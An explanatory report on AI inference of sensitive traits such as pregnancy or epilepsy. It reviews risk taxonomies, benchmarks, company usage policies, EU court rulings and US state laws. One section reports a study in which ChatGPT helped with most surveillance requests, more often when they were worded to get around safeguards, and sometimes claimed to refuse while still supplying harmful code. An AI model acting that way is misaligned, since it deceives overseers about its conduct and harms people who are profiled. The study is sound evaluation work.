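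Surveillance is classified separately, in subdomain 4.1, among the acts of malicious people. The definition covers large-scale operations that aim to manipulate politics, public opinion and behaviour. A government searching for its critics fits this well. Most people would also call it surveillance if a firm scanned all its employees' messages for signs of pregnancy, but this fits the definition badly because the firm probably wants to save on parental leave.

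The applicant's lost job might belong under unfair discrimination (1.1), but that subdomain covers unequal treatment "by AI", and here the manager rejected her. If she was not pregnant, her case falls outside the title of 2.1 because of the word "correctly", which the older taxonomy also uses, though it would fit the description below the title. Her case fits subdomain 3.1, on false information, no better than it fit the older misinformation category.

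### Categories from real incidents

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023) based the taxonomy in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* on incidents that had already happened. From a public database of 1,049 controversies involving AI and algorithms, they reviewed the 364 with a privacy label and kept 310. They added 11 more from a random sample of 69 cases without that label. They sorted these 321 incidents using Solove's 2006 taxonomy of privacy problems, adjusting it where the cases did not fit. In 298 of the incidents, AI had created the privacy risk or made it worse.

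The result is a list of 12 types of risk, and the manager's question belongs mainly under "aggregation". Lee, Yang and colleagues use that word for combining pieces of data about someone to infer facts that aren't stated in the data, so it includes attribute inference. They found 49 such incidents. In one, a start-up scanned thousands of social media posts to judge whether a babysitter was likely to take drugs or bully people. In another, Argentina's government used a model in 2018 to predict teenage pregnancies in poor areas from girls' names and addresses.

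They added one type that Solove did not have, "phrenology/physiognomy", for inferring someone's character, preferences or emotions from physical attributes. Its 27 incidents include a program that guessed sexual orientation from photographs and one that judged honesty from a voice. If a recruiter used a model to infer an applicant's trustworthiness from their voice in a recorded interview, the inference would therefore fall under phrenology/physiognomy, but the same inference from the transcript would fall under aggregation.

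Lee, Yang and colleagues defend the distinction by arguing that people have some awareness of and control over data such as their purchases, but not over their faces, and that inferences from faces are unfounded, whereas aggregation mostly combines facts. Neither argument works very well for text. The woman who wrote about strobe lights did not know what she was revealing, and few people choose their dialect. A guess about sexual orientation from someone's prose may also be as unfounded as one from a photograph. Separating inferences by whether they have any scientific basis would make more sense, though coders would find that harder to judge than whether the input was a picture.

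Other types also apply to what the manager did. He used emails about an interview for a different purpose ("secondary use") and did not tell the applicant ("exclusion"). Telling his colleagues would add "disclosure". If she was not pregnant, spreading the claim would count as "distortion", which covers false information about people. The examples given for that type, however, are AI-generated voices and images. Before sorting the cases, the researchers removed those they saw as problems of bias or inaccuracy rather than privacy, which may have included some false labels.

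Basing a taxonomy on reported incidents limits speculation, but it favours harms that journalists notice. Cameras and facial recognition dominate the 321 cases. A job applicant who learns only that someone else was hired doesn't know of any harm to report. The researchers also copied the database in August 2023, when chatbots were still new.

### How the information gets out

Mireshghallah and Li sort incidents by how personal data is exposed. Their five types are leaks of training data, leaks of whole chats through the provider, leaks through AI agents and connected documents, attribute inference, and aggregation by web search. This scheme classifies the manager's case most precisely, as attribute inference, in which someone feeds available data to a model to learn about a bystander.

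The taxonomy still fits these harms imperfectly. Its table allows only for malicious users, so a manager who means well has no obvious place in it. It also defines the victim as the person whose data someone reveals. A wrong guess reveals nothing true, so the taxonomy does not clearly cover a woman who loses her job over a pregnancy she does not have.

Mireshghallah and Li used their types to measure what researchers study. Of the 1,322 papers in their sample, 5.8% (about 77) dealt with attribute inference, 2% with agents, and 0.2% (about three) with aggregation. The neglect was worst at machine-learning conferences, where these three types together made up 4.4% of privacy papers, compared with 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at language-processing conferences.

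The 5.8% figure is a rough estimate. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sorted the papers, and it matched the researchers' own labels 96% of the time on a sample of 50. A 4% error rate across the whole collection would misfile about 53 papers, which could considerably change a category of 77. Terminology also complicates the count, because in older security research an "attribute inference attack" usually means recovering a missing detail about someone in the training data, and Mireshghallah and Li count those papers under training-data leaks. Many of the 77 also predate large language models and study other software.

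None of this changes the main finding, because 92% of the papers are about leaks of training data or chats, and a few dozen errors could not overturn so large a majority. A count of papers can't establish whether researchers have their priorities wrong. Mireshghallah and Li suggest that researchers concentrate on leaks because communities have grown up around particular tools, such as differential privacy and encrypted computation. That seems likely, since no comparable tool existed for attribute inference.

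A taxonomy based on system failures leaves out what the manager did. *Privacy in the Age of AI* (Billiris, Gill and Bandara, 2025) collects 19 privacy risks from 45 studies and groups them under datasets, models, infrastructure and insiders. Most are breakdowns or attacks, such as unprotected storage, stolen access and prompts that trick a model into revealing secrets, and the manager's question involved neither. The nearest entry is probably "malicious insider actions", but it covers staff who steal, expose or misuse sensitive data, and the emails were not sensitive until the model interpreted them. The paper ranks human error first because all 45 studies mention it, so the ranking reflects how often academics write about a risk, not how often it hurts anyone.

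### A government list that covers wrong guesses

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for companies. The generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists data privacy as one of 12 risks. That entry covers models that infer sensitive data by "stitching together" information from different sources. It adds that such an inference can hurt someone even if inaccurate, and that wrong or inappropriate inferences can contribute to adverse decisions. It then refers readers to the entry on harmful bias.

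NIST's explanation therefore covers most of what happened to the applicant: the guess, the possibility that it was wrong, the decision and the discrimination. The short definition in NIST's list mentions leaks, unauthorised use, disclosure and deanonymisation but not inference, so a company that copied only the 12 definitions into a checklist would miss the manager's question. NIST also limited the profile to risks with existing evidence, so it regarded inference as a present problem in July 2024.

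| Scheme | What it sorts by | The manager's question | If she is not pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, causal | Who or what causes the risk, intent and timing | Human, intentional, after deployment; or AI, unintentional | The same |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, domains | Area of risk | Privacy (2.1), perhaps discrimination (1.1) | Unclear |
| Lee, Yang and colleagues | What happens to personal data in real incidents | Aggregation, secondary use, exclusion | Distortion, if he spreads the claim |
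| Mireshghallah and Li | Route of exposure | Attribute inference | Unclear |
| Billiris and colleagues | Part of the system that fails | No good fit | No good fit |
| NIST | Outcome, object or source of the risk | Data privacy, leading to harmful bias | Covered explicitly |

### Is privacy still a main risk?

In a footnote, NIST suggests dividing its 12 risks into failures of the model, misuse by people and effects on society. Data privacy is the only risk in all three groups. NIST took this division partly from the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety. The report's first full edition, in January 2025, had a separate section on privacy.

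The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no longer has a separate section on privacy, though the subject comes up in places. The report covers only the most capable AI systems and "emerging risks" at the frontier of what they can do. The main risks it covers include cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and effects on jobs.

The EU has made a similar choice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the AI Act. It covers the most advanced general-purpose models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. All signatories must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights.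 Each company would therefore have to decide for itself whether mass profiling is one of them.

There is a reasonable case for leaving privacy out. The chapter's drafters say it covers risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Inferring someone's home town is not one of them, since a freely available Llama 2 model could make such inferences fairly well in 2023. The chapter also expressly leaves room for other EU laws, and the EU already has a detailed law on personal data.

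The case is weaker for AI agents, because their ability to match private investigators at desk research for $16 a person is recent and improves with the model. Leaving this ability off the list does not make its use legal. But companies publish long safety evaluations of their new models, and they are most likely to test for the risks listed in these frameworks.

### From a category to a test

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) write in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that almost all taxonomies stop at naming risks. They work for Eticas, which audits AI systems, so they have an interest in making this criticism. But it is fair, since none of the schemes in the table comes with a ready-made test for attribute inference. Other researchers have turned privacy categories into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with rules for scoring the answers.

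Do-Not-Answer, from 2023, contains 939 prompts that a responsible model should decline. It adapts the categories of Weidinger and colleagues and keeps leaking and inferring private information under one heading. Its prompts are short, standalone questions, which test inference poorly because they give the model no writing to infer from. A model asked this way for a stranger's medical history can only repeat something memorised, make something up or decline. If it declines, that doesn't show what it would do with ten of the stranger's emails.

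AILuminate, from the industry and research group MLCommons, grades chatbots from "poor" to "excellent" by how often they give unacceptable answers. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has 12 hazard categories. The privacy category covers answers containing sensitive, non-public personal information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. Losing a job damages financial security, so a strict assessor could count the answer about the applicant. But the wording seems meant for addresses, passwords and bank details. It might not cover outing someone to their family, which could ruin their life without threatening their physical, digital or financial security.

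AIR-Bench 2024 nominally has the best coverage. It covers 314 types of risk drawn from government regulations and company policies, with 5,694 prompts, or about 18 for each type. It lists unauthorised inference separately from disclosure and tracking, with entries for different kinds of data such as health records and location, so a developer can see a score for inference alone. With so few prompts per type, though, one answer could change a model's score on inferring health data by more than five percentage points.

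All three benchmarks mostly reward refusal, which suits questions that nobody should answer. But there may be good reason for a medical tool to answer the manager's question. A model that refused everyone would get full marks on a test containing only the manager's version. To measure judgement instead of caution, a benchmark would need to pair prompts that have the same text but different purposes, and penalise wrong refusals as well as wrong answers.

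### What AI companies forbid

Companies also use categories in their usage policies, the rules that customers accept. OpenAI's October 2025 version is the most explicit about inference. It prohibits evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, and lists inferring sensitive attributes as an example. This rules out the manager's question regardless of whether his guess is right or he is cruel. Read literally, the policy may also prohibit an auditor from estimating applicants' ethnic origin to check a bank for discrimination.

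Anthropic's policy of September 2025 forbids collecting private information such as health data without permission, and tracking people's location, emotions or communications without their consent. Its rule on deducing race, religion, politics or sexual orientation concerns systems that use biometric data, so guessing someone's religion from her face breaks the rule but guessing it from her emails does not. The line that Lee, Yang and colleagues draw around phrenology is similar and leaves the same gap. The manager would probably still break Anthropic's policy, because he sought health information that the applicant had not agreed to give.

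Google's December 2024 policy prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data without consent where the law requires it. It also restricts automated decisions in areas such as employment when no human supervises them. That rule would not stop the manager, because he supervised the decision himself. Whether he needed the applicant's consent would depend on the law.

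These rules apply to customers, not to the companies that write them. OpenAI infers traits when it estimates its users' ages and looks for signs of distress in their chats. A ban on customers making similar inferences does not determine whether OpenAI may make them.

A policy's enforcement is harder to judge than its wording. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China after their users worked on a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) cite that case as proof that companies can disrupt such misuse, but note that OpenAI revealed little about whether its automated filters helped detect the activity.

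### Asking ChatGPT to help with surveillance

Hussain and Vincent tested how ChatGPT responds to requests of this kind. They defined seven areas of risk, from planning camera networks to inferring sensitive traits, based on Weidinger and colleagues' categories and on reports of real surveillance systems. They wrote 110 requests and submitted them through ChatGPT's free public website in spring 2026.

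| Requests | Substantive help |
|---|---|
| In plain language | 33 of 55 (60%) |
| Worded to get around safeguards | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| All | 73 of 110 (66%) |

ChatGPT gave substantive help with 11 of the 16 requests about inferring private traits. Many of the requests seem to conflict with OpenAI's policy, so the written ban on profiling evidently did not reliably prevent the model from helping.

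As Hussain and Vincent warn, these percentages do not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. They adjusted their approach after a pilot, ran each request only once (apart from retrying some that failed) and relied on one person to label the answers. Labels from two language models matched that person's between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time, so the labels are probably sound. The choice of requests is the bigger limitation, because a different set could have produced a very different total. OpenAI may also have changed the model since. Still, the study shows that anyone could get help in the spring of 2026, often without any special wording.

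### Does it matter that categories overlap?

Critics of taxonomies often complain that one event fits several categories. This was common in the incident study, where the counts for the 12 types add up to 820 labels for 321 incidents, or about 2.6 each.

A test by Lee, Yang and colleagues suggests that people can still apply overlapping categories consistently if they may pick more than one. Two people independently labelled 65 incidents, choosing as many types as applied. Their agreement averaged 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Both had practised on the same 132 cases beforehand, so newcomers would probably agree less.

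Different meanings for the same word are a worse problem. Lee, Yang and colleagues include inference under aggregation, but Mireshghallah and Li do not. Aggregation accounts for 15% of the incidents in the first study and 0.2% of the papers in the second, but because of this difference, the figures don't show that researchers have almost completely ignored a common harm. Adding the papers on inference brings their share to 6%, which is still low but not close to zero. Even this comparison is loose, because the first study covers all kinds of AI products and the second covers research on modern machine learning.

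### How bad is it?

Most of these lists class a guess that someone is pregnant as the same risk whether it leads to them losing a job or seeing an unwanted advert for nappies. A company with limited time needs to know which harm to deal with first. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences are, but leaves organisations to work out both.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues offer a severity scale, which they illustrate with a model that reveals an email address someone has given it in confidence. In published tests, an early version of GPT-4 did this in 0% of trials with a plain request, 51% after the prompt included one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after it included three. The firm's thresholds turn these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5, and the worst one sets the grade, an E. Averaging the three rates would give 45% and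 hide that the model consistently withheld the address only when the request was plain.

They judge memorisation leaks more strictly, with the top severity rating starting at 30% instead of 60%. They reason that someone who typed in personal data has some idea of the exposure, while someone whose data was in the training set has none. By that logic, attribute inference should also get a strict threshold, because people rarely know what their writing reveals.

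The scale's basic weakness, however, is that it mainly measures how often a model fails and hardly measures the resulting harm. At a failure rate of 51%, revealing an email address and revealing a pregnancy would both score 4. The firm accepts that a single leak may deserve a higher score in regulated settings, but it keeps most of its thresholds private, so outsiders can't check how it applies them.

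Defenders of plain lists can reasonably reply that a category has no fixed severity, because the harm depends on who is asking and why. This implies that someone should rate severity once the product is known. In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a tool for doing this with the 12 risk types from the incident study. A product team describes what it plans to build, imagines how each type of risk could arise and for whom, and rates how relevant and severe it would be. A team making recruitment software would presumably rate guesses about pregnancy as severe, while a team making an antenatal app would worry more about who else could see them.

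In a trial, 24 practitioners without privacy expertise used the tool, and 13 privacy experts judged their assessments to be of high quality. A version of the tool with suggestions from a language model did better than a plain template. The experts judged only the written assessments, and nobody has shown that the resulting products harm fewer people. Teams that rate their own products also have a motive to be lenient.

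### Harm assembled from ordinary requests

Refusal tests work best when a request is obviously harmful. Some benchmark makers ensure this by leaving out any prompt that could be innocent, as Hussain and Vincent report of SocialHarmBench, a set of 585 prompts on social and political harms. This makes scoring easier but excludes requests that a manager might realistically make. Without mentioning pregnancy, he could ask for a summary of each candidate's likely availability over the next year, and the model might note that one of them may need several months off from June.

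The surveillance study supports this criticism. ChatGPT complied most with requests that combined several surveillance methods, giving substantive help with 11 of 12. Hussain and Vincent think it failed to detect that parts that look harmless can be dangerous in combination. They also found four answers in which the model said it was refusing but supplied harmful code anyway. Neither of the two automated scoring programs they tried rated those answers as harmful overall, so a developer relying on them would have recorded all four as successful refusals.

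Developers can reply that no model could refuse every request that might contribute to harm. Employers have to plan around absences, for example, and the same code can detect fraud or track dissidents. They can add that a stricter filter would mostly inconvenience honest users, while determined users would reword their questions. Both points are largely true, and they are reasons to test something other than single answers. Testers could score whole conversations, or give a recruitment tool pairs of applications that differ only in hints of pregnancy and compare whom it recommends. That comparison would expose the harm even if the word "pregnant" never appeared in a question or an answer.

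## Does the law treat an inferred trait as sensitive data?

In the European Union, a trait that a company infers about someone usually counts as sensitive data, even if the inference is wrong. In the United States, it depends on the state. The information used to make the inference is harder to classify. EU judges have held that ordinary data can be sensitive if someone could deduce a protected trait from it, and language models may make that possible for much of what people write.

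### What the label changes

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of sensitive data unless one of ten exceptions applies. A company can often process ordinary personal data without consent by relying on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. Article 9 does not include that option, so most businesses need explicit consent to process sensitive data.

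The regulation applies to automated processing and organised files, but exempts purely personal or household activities, so it doesn't cover a friend who silently guesses that a woman has epilepsy. It covers a firm that labels a million people with inferred traits, and a manager who pastes an applicant's emails into a chatbot, because he is acting for his employer.

### A partner's name

The first of the rulings that matter most for inference is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and published the declarations online. The case arose after one of them was punished for not filing a declaration, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

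The Court held that publishing a partner's name counts as processing sensitive data if the name can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation, even though a partner's name is not on the Article 9 list. For example, if a man declares that his partner is called Jonas, readers can infer that he is probably gay.

The judges rejected a narrower reading of Article 9 that would protect an inferred political opinion but not an inferred sexual orientation. That reading relies on a difference in wording. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin, politics, religion or union membership, but to data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The judges accepted that "concerning" seems to suggest a more direct link. They decided against the narrower reading partly because the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" someone's health, and partly because it would defeat the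 purpose of the extra protection.

The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *What is in a name* that names like Max, Alex or Pat are only combinations of letters, and that together they reveal no more than a likely sexual orientation. This is true, but someone can lose a job because of a likely orientation.

### Web visits and pharmacy orders

The second case began when Germany's competition authority objected to how Facebook collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked it to their accounts. In July 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this counts as processing sensitive data if it can reveal a protected trait, whether the user's or someone else's. In some cases, visiting a site may be enough, even if the user types nothing into it.

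The Court left it to the German judges to check whether Facebook's data allowed this. Truth on the Market (2023), a blog on law and economics, complained that the ruling gave little guidance on how to decide. The complaint is fair, because a visit to a dating site for gay men reveals much more about a person than a visit to a newspaper's politics page, though both could reveal something.

The third case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *ND v DR* (2024), concerned a German pharmacist who had been selling medicines on Amazon since 2017. The medicines did not require a prescription, but only pharmacies could legally sell them. The pharmacist collected customers' names, delivery addresses and details of the products they ordered. A rival pharmacist sued, arguing that customers had to consent first because their orders contained health data.

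The judges agreed with the rival that the order data was health data. They held that data qualifies if it can reveal something about a person's health through "an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". An order for a medicine links the medicine and its uses to an identifiable person. Bird & Bird point out that the Court went against the opinion of its Advocate General, a legal adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide.

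The ruling also lets EU countries allow competitors to sue over breaches of the GDPR. This could matter a good deal for inference, because people rarely find out what a company has inferred about them. A competitor may know how the practice works and has a commercial reason to stop it.

### Do wrong guesses count?

The Court held in both the Facebook and the pharmacy rulings that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The 99,000 healthy people on the firm's epilepsy list therefore have the same protection as the 9,000 who have epilepsy, although several of the risk taxonomies have no clear category for them.

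False claims about someone's sex life are still sensitive data, as the law firm eh.at explains in its account of a December 2025 judgment by the Court. In 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian website with a woman's photographs and phone number, falsely claiming that she offered sexual services. The site removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. The Court ruled that the site's operator was responsible for the personal data in the advertisement.

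According to *Data protection* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, operators of online marketplaces must now identify whether an advertisement contains sensitive data before publishing it. They must also check beforehand that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. Operators will probably want software that can recognise sensitive data, so the duty may lead to more automated analysis of what people write.

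The law is less clear about inferences that are merely possible. In the pharmacy case, customers might have been buying the medicine for somebody else. The judges held that it was enough if the medicine was for the customer with "a certain degree of probability", but they did not say how high that probability must be.

Once the firm writes "probable epilepsy" next to a woman's name, the entry is plainly about her health, however weak the evidence for it. Her posts about concerts and bedtimes are harder to classify. Someone could deduce an illness from them, which fits the Court's wording, but people who just dislike strobe lights could write similar posts.

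### Does it matter that the posts were public?

Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". A company that profiles people from their social media posts would try to rely on it.

In the Facebook case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this exception applies only if the person intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data available to the general public. Visiting a website doesn't meet that test, and clicking a "Like" button meets it only if the user has deliberately chosen settings that let anyone see the click. The exception covers only data about the person who published it, so if a man posts about his sister's depression, it doesn't apply to her illness.

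The woman with epilepsy intended to publish her remark about strobe lights but not her diagnosis, so a court that took the test literally would probably find that she never made the diagnosis public. In October 2024 the Court decided a related point in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. It held that this did not allow Facebook to process other data about his orientation that it had gathered elsewhere. The ruling is close to Rumbold and Wilson's view that publishing one fact does not give up a right over another.

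### The definition that the Commission dropped

A draft of the European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, leaked in November 2025, would have undone most of these rulings. According to PYMNTS, a financial news site, only data that "directly reveals" a protected trait about a specific person would have stayed sensitive, which excluded information derived by comparison, cross-referencing or deduction. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* gives the statement "I am Muslim" as an example of data that would still have qualified, and a pattern of visits to a health clinic as an example of data that would not.

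| Data | EU law now | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| A post saying "I am Muslim" | Sensitive | Sensitive |
| A record of visits to a political party's website | Sensitive if it allows someone to deduce the visitor's opinions | Not sensitive |
| Posts about strobe lights and giving up driving | Arguably sensitive | Not sensitive |
| A firm's note saying "probable epilepsy", deduced from those posts | Sensitive, even if wrong | Probably not sensitive |

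The last row is the most worrying. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, understood the draft to mean that traits deduced through profiling would no longer automatically be sensitive. A lawyer could have argued that the note directly states an illness, however the company arrived at it. But the draft's exclusion of deduced information supported the opposite conclusion, and companies would have had good reason to rely on it.

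The Commission removed this definition before publishing the proposal later that month. Anu Talus, who chaired the umbrella group of Europe's data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The published version instead adds exceptions to the ban, including one for developing and operating AI, as an analysis on the legal site Mondaq explains. Under the Commission's text, companies would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found. If removing it took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep it out of the system's answers and away from other people.

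The Court's rulings help explain why developers want this exception. If text is sensitive whenever someone could deduce a protected trait from it, any large collection of text contains a lot of sensitive data, and nobody could get explicit consent from everyone who wrote it. But the safeguards mainly address leaks of memorised data and would do little to stop a customer's chatbot from inferring an illness.

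In March 2026, Latvia objected that an exception for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies, according to comments published by the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate. White reports that the Council nevertheless kept an exception for AI training, with added safeguards, in the position it agreed on 21 October and announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

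The European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and the final negotiations can start only after that. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of the members' amendments for its *Ranking* of which politicians support stronger protection. The present definition and the Court's rulings apply in the meantime.

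### A ban that covers faces but not captions

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinion, trade union membership, religious or philosophical belief, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban is the closest thing in EU law to a direct prohibition on attribute inference, though its list of traits does not include health.

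The ban does not cover text because, under the Act's definition, biometric data must come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of a face. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a banned system that analyses social media photos to guess the political orientation of the people who uploaded them. A system that made the same guess from the photos' captions would not break the ban.

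The Commission's guidelines on a related ban, which covers reading people's emotions at work and in schools, treat the rhythm of someone's typing as biometric, but not the content of what they typed. This suggests that writing style is not a behavioural characteristic, at least under that ban, although someone could argue that it is.

The AI Act's ban, like the phrenology category of Lee, Yang and colleagues, treats a voice differently from a transcript. A recruiter may not use software that infers from an applicant's voice that he is gay, but the ban does not apply if a language model infers this from his words alone. The GDPR still protects him in both cases, but unlike the ban, it allows exceptions such as explicit consent.

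### American states that name inferences

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules differ from state to state. Some states mention inferences in their laws, while others copied the word "revealing" from European law without defining what it covers.

California's consumer privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a company for their data are entitled to see its internal inferences about them, even those it drew from public information. California also lets people limit how a company uses their sensitive data, but only if the company uses the data to infer characteristics, so the company's purpose matters in a way that it doesn't under the EU rulings.

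Colorado's regulators included "sensitive data inferences" in their rules. A company generally needs consent to make one. It doesn't need consent for people over 13 if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person, the company shares the inference with nobody, and the company deletes it within 24 hours.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, from 2023, is the most explicit on this question. It protects health data that a company infers, including by machine learning, from information unrelated to health. The attorney general's guidance uses the Target story as an example of how a pregnancy prediction score is protected health data, although the purchases behind it might not be. Unlike most state privacy laws, the act also lets people sue.

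Virginia's general privacy law covers data "revealing" traits such as religious beliefs, sexual orientation or a health "diagnosis", but does not mention inferences. A court there could follow the European judges and read "revealing" broadly, but a guess that someone has epilepsy is not a diagnosis. The law also exempts much information that people have made public. In 2025 Virginia added a separate rule on reproductive and sexual health that explicitly covers inferred data, so an inferred pregnancy now has clearer protection there than inferred epilepsy.

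| State | Does the law or its rules name inferences? | A firm's note saying "probable epilepsy" |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | The person can ask to see it and can limit some uses |
| Colorado | Yes | The firm generally needs consent |
| Washington | Yes, for health | Protected as health data, and the person can sue |
| Virginia | Only for reproductive and sexual health | Unclear |

### A federal case about sensitive inferences

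The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices even without a privacy law. Its 2024 case against the location data company Gravy Analytics included a charge specifically about inference. According to the complaint, the company sold data on people's movements, used that data to infer their medical decisions, political activities and religious views, and sold those inferences as well. The final order, in January 2025, restricted the company's use of sensitive location data and required it to delete its past location data and the products it had built from that data.

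One of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson, supported other parts of the case but dissented on this charge. He argued that the FTC can object to how a company obtains data, but that the law does not limit what someone may conclude from lawfully obtained data. His position is nearly the same as the Inference Principle that Mainz defends in moral philosophy. Ferguson became the agency's chair that January, so the case is a weak guide to what the FTC would do about a language model that infers people's religion from their posts.

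The case also concerned a company that sold its inferences, so it offers little guidance on one that keeps them private and uses them to decide which ads to show.

### Solove's case against the statutes

Solove's October 2026 essay argues that inference breaks both of the main tools of privacy law.

The first tool is notice and consent. Solove objects that inferences go beyond the notice, and that a company may not know what its data can reveal because researchers keep discovering new connections. Without knowing what AI can infer, he writes, "we're flying blind". He cites an overview of 327 studies in which researchers inferred traits ranging from income to religion.

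This is a strong objection to laws that rely on consent, but Solove exaggerates how far it applies to Europe when he writes that the GDPR requires people to opt in. Consent is only one of the six grounds the GDPR gives companies for processing ordinary data. The GDPR also requires companies to state a specific purpose before they use data. A shop that collects sales records for accounting and then secretly uses them to look for pregnant customers has broken that rule. Solove's point still holds for a company that states a vague purpose, such as "improving our services", and later finds that this wording lets it infer much more than anyone expected.

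The second tool, extra protection for sensitive data, requires somebody to decide which data is sensitive. Solove argues that inferences put these laws "in a bind". If a law doesn't cover them, a company can avoid the extra rules by deducing a person's religion instead of asking about it. But covering them makes ordinary data sensitive too, because so much of it can reveal something sensitive when combined.

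Ordinary purchases can together reveal a sensitive trait. If 2% of a shop's customers are pregnant, and pregnant customers are twice as likely as others to buy unscented lotion, then about 4% of those who buy it are pregnant, so the purchase alone reveals very little. A customer who buys five products that each independently double the odds of pregnancy has about a 40% chance of being pregnant, and one who buys ten has about a 95% chance. Real purchases are often correlated, so a shop would need more of them to be as certain. But none of these products is sensitive on its own, and there is no clear point at which the purchase records become health data.

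### Everything or nothing?

Read literally, the European rulings could extend the sensitive category to almost all data. A supermarket would need explicit consent to record the sale of lotion, and a forum would need it to store a post about strobe lights. Supermarkets and forums do not generally ask for such consent. If they did, people would face so many requests that they would click "yes" without reading, and the category would protect very little.

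The law still allows some uses of sensitive data. In the pharmacy case, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that a pharmacist could process orders with explicit consent, or where health care made it necessary. These exceptions suit a pharmacy, whose customers expect questions about their health, but they help a supermarket much less, because it provides no health care and has no obvious moment to ask for consent.

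Another reply is to count data as sensitive only if it makes a trait fairly likely. The order for a specific medicine would then be sensitive, but the lotion would not. This seems reasonable for raw data, though the threshold would need constant revision as models improve. It would be a bad rule for labels, because the least accurate systems would be exempt. Only about 8% of the people on the firm's epilepsy list have epilepsy, so the firm could argue that its labels reveal too little to count, even though their inaccuracy is a large part of the problem.

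Other regulators look at what the company is trying to do. Britain's data protection authority, which enforces the UK's own version of the GDPR, has advised companies to consider how certain an inference is and whether they are drawing it deliberately. The Washington and Colorado rules work in a similar way. Under this approach, the supermarket could keep its sales records without special consent until it started looking for pregnant customers.

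A rule about deliberate inference is probably the most workable answer, but the European judges had a good reason to say that a company's aim doesn't matter. An advertising system can learn that people who write about bedtimes and strobe lights tend to click on ads for seizure medicine, and show them more of those ads. It would then be treating them as people with epilepsy, and the rule might miss this entirely because no employee asked the system to find them and no database contains the word "epilepsy".

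Solove would prefer to regulate uses and risks rather than types of data, and the right to reasonable inferences would require companies to justify risky inferences. Under either approach, regulators would not have to decide whether lotion purchases are health data. They would still need to know what the company is doing, and a list of protected traits at least helps them decide what to look for first.

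The sensitive-data category works much better for inferred traits than for the data used to infer them. A record that someone is probably gay, ill or Muslim is easy to recognise, and there is little downside to protecting it from the moment a company creates it, whether or not it is correct. But the raw posts and receipts remain a problem. A thief who copies a shop's sales records before anyone has analysed them can infer customers' traits in an afternoon, even though the shop never recorded those traits.

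## What protects people against inference, and how well?

Rewriting a text with a language model can more than halve the number of traits that another model infers correctly, but the rewrite usually loses part of what the writer meant. Deleting names and places is much less effective. Most other protections either depend on the cooperation of whoever is making the inference or have little evidence that they work. Researchers have mostly tested protections on traits such as age and location, so it is unclear how well they would hide an illness or a religion.

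### Being careful about what one writes

The easiest protection is to leave out revealing details, but people have to recognise those details first. For *Beyond PII*, Synthia Wang, Nick Feamster and two colleagues surveyed 240 American adults in summer 2025. Each participant read four short invented comments, each of which gave away one of eight traits, such as the writer's occupation. The participants rated how likely a language model was to infer each of the eight traits.

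Participants averaged 48% at recognising the trait that a model could infer. Random answers would have scored 40%, because two of the five ratings ("likely" and "very likely") counted as correct. Participants did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely used them. Many participants also suspected inferences that the comments did not support, so people who relied on their own judgement would delete harmless details and miss revealing ones.

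The researchers then told the participants which trait each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer that trait. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same task and also tried Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information in messages to chatbots and replaces it with a placeholder or a vaguer phrase.

| Who or what rewrote the comment | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
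|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, with placeholders | 24% |
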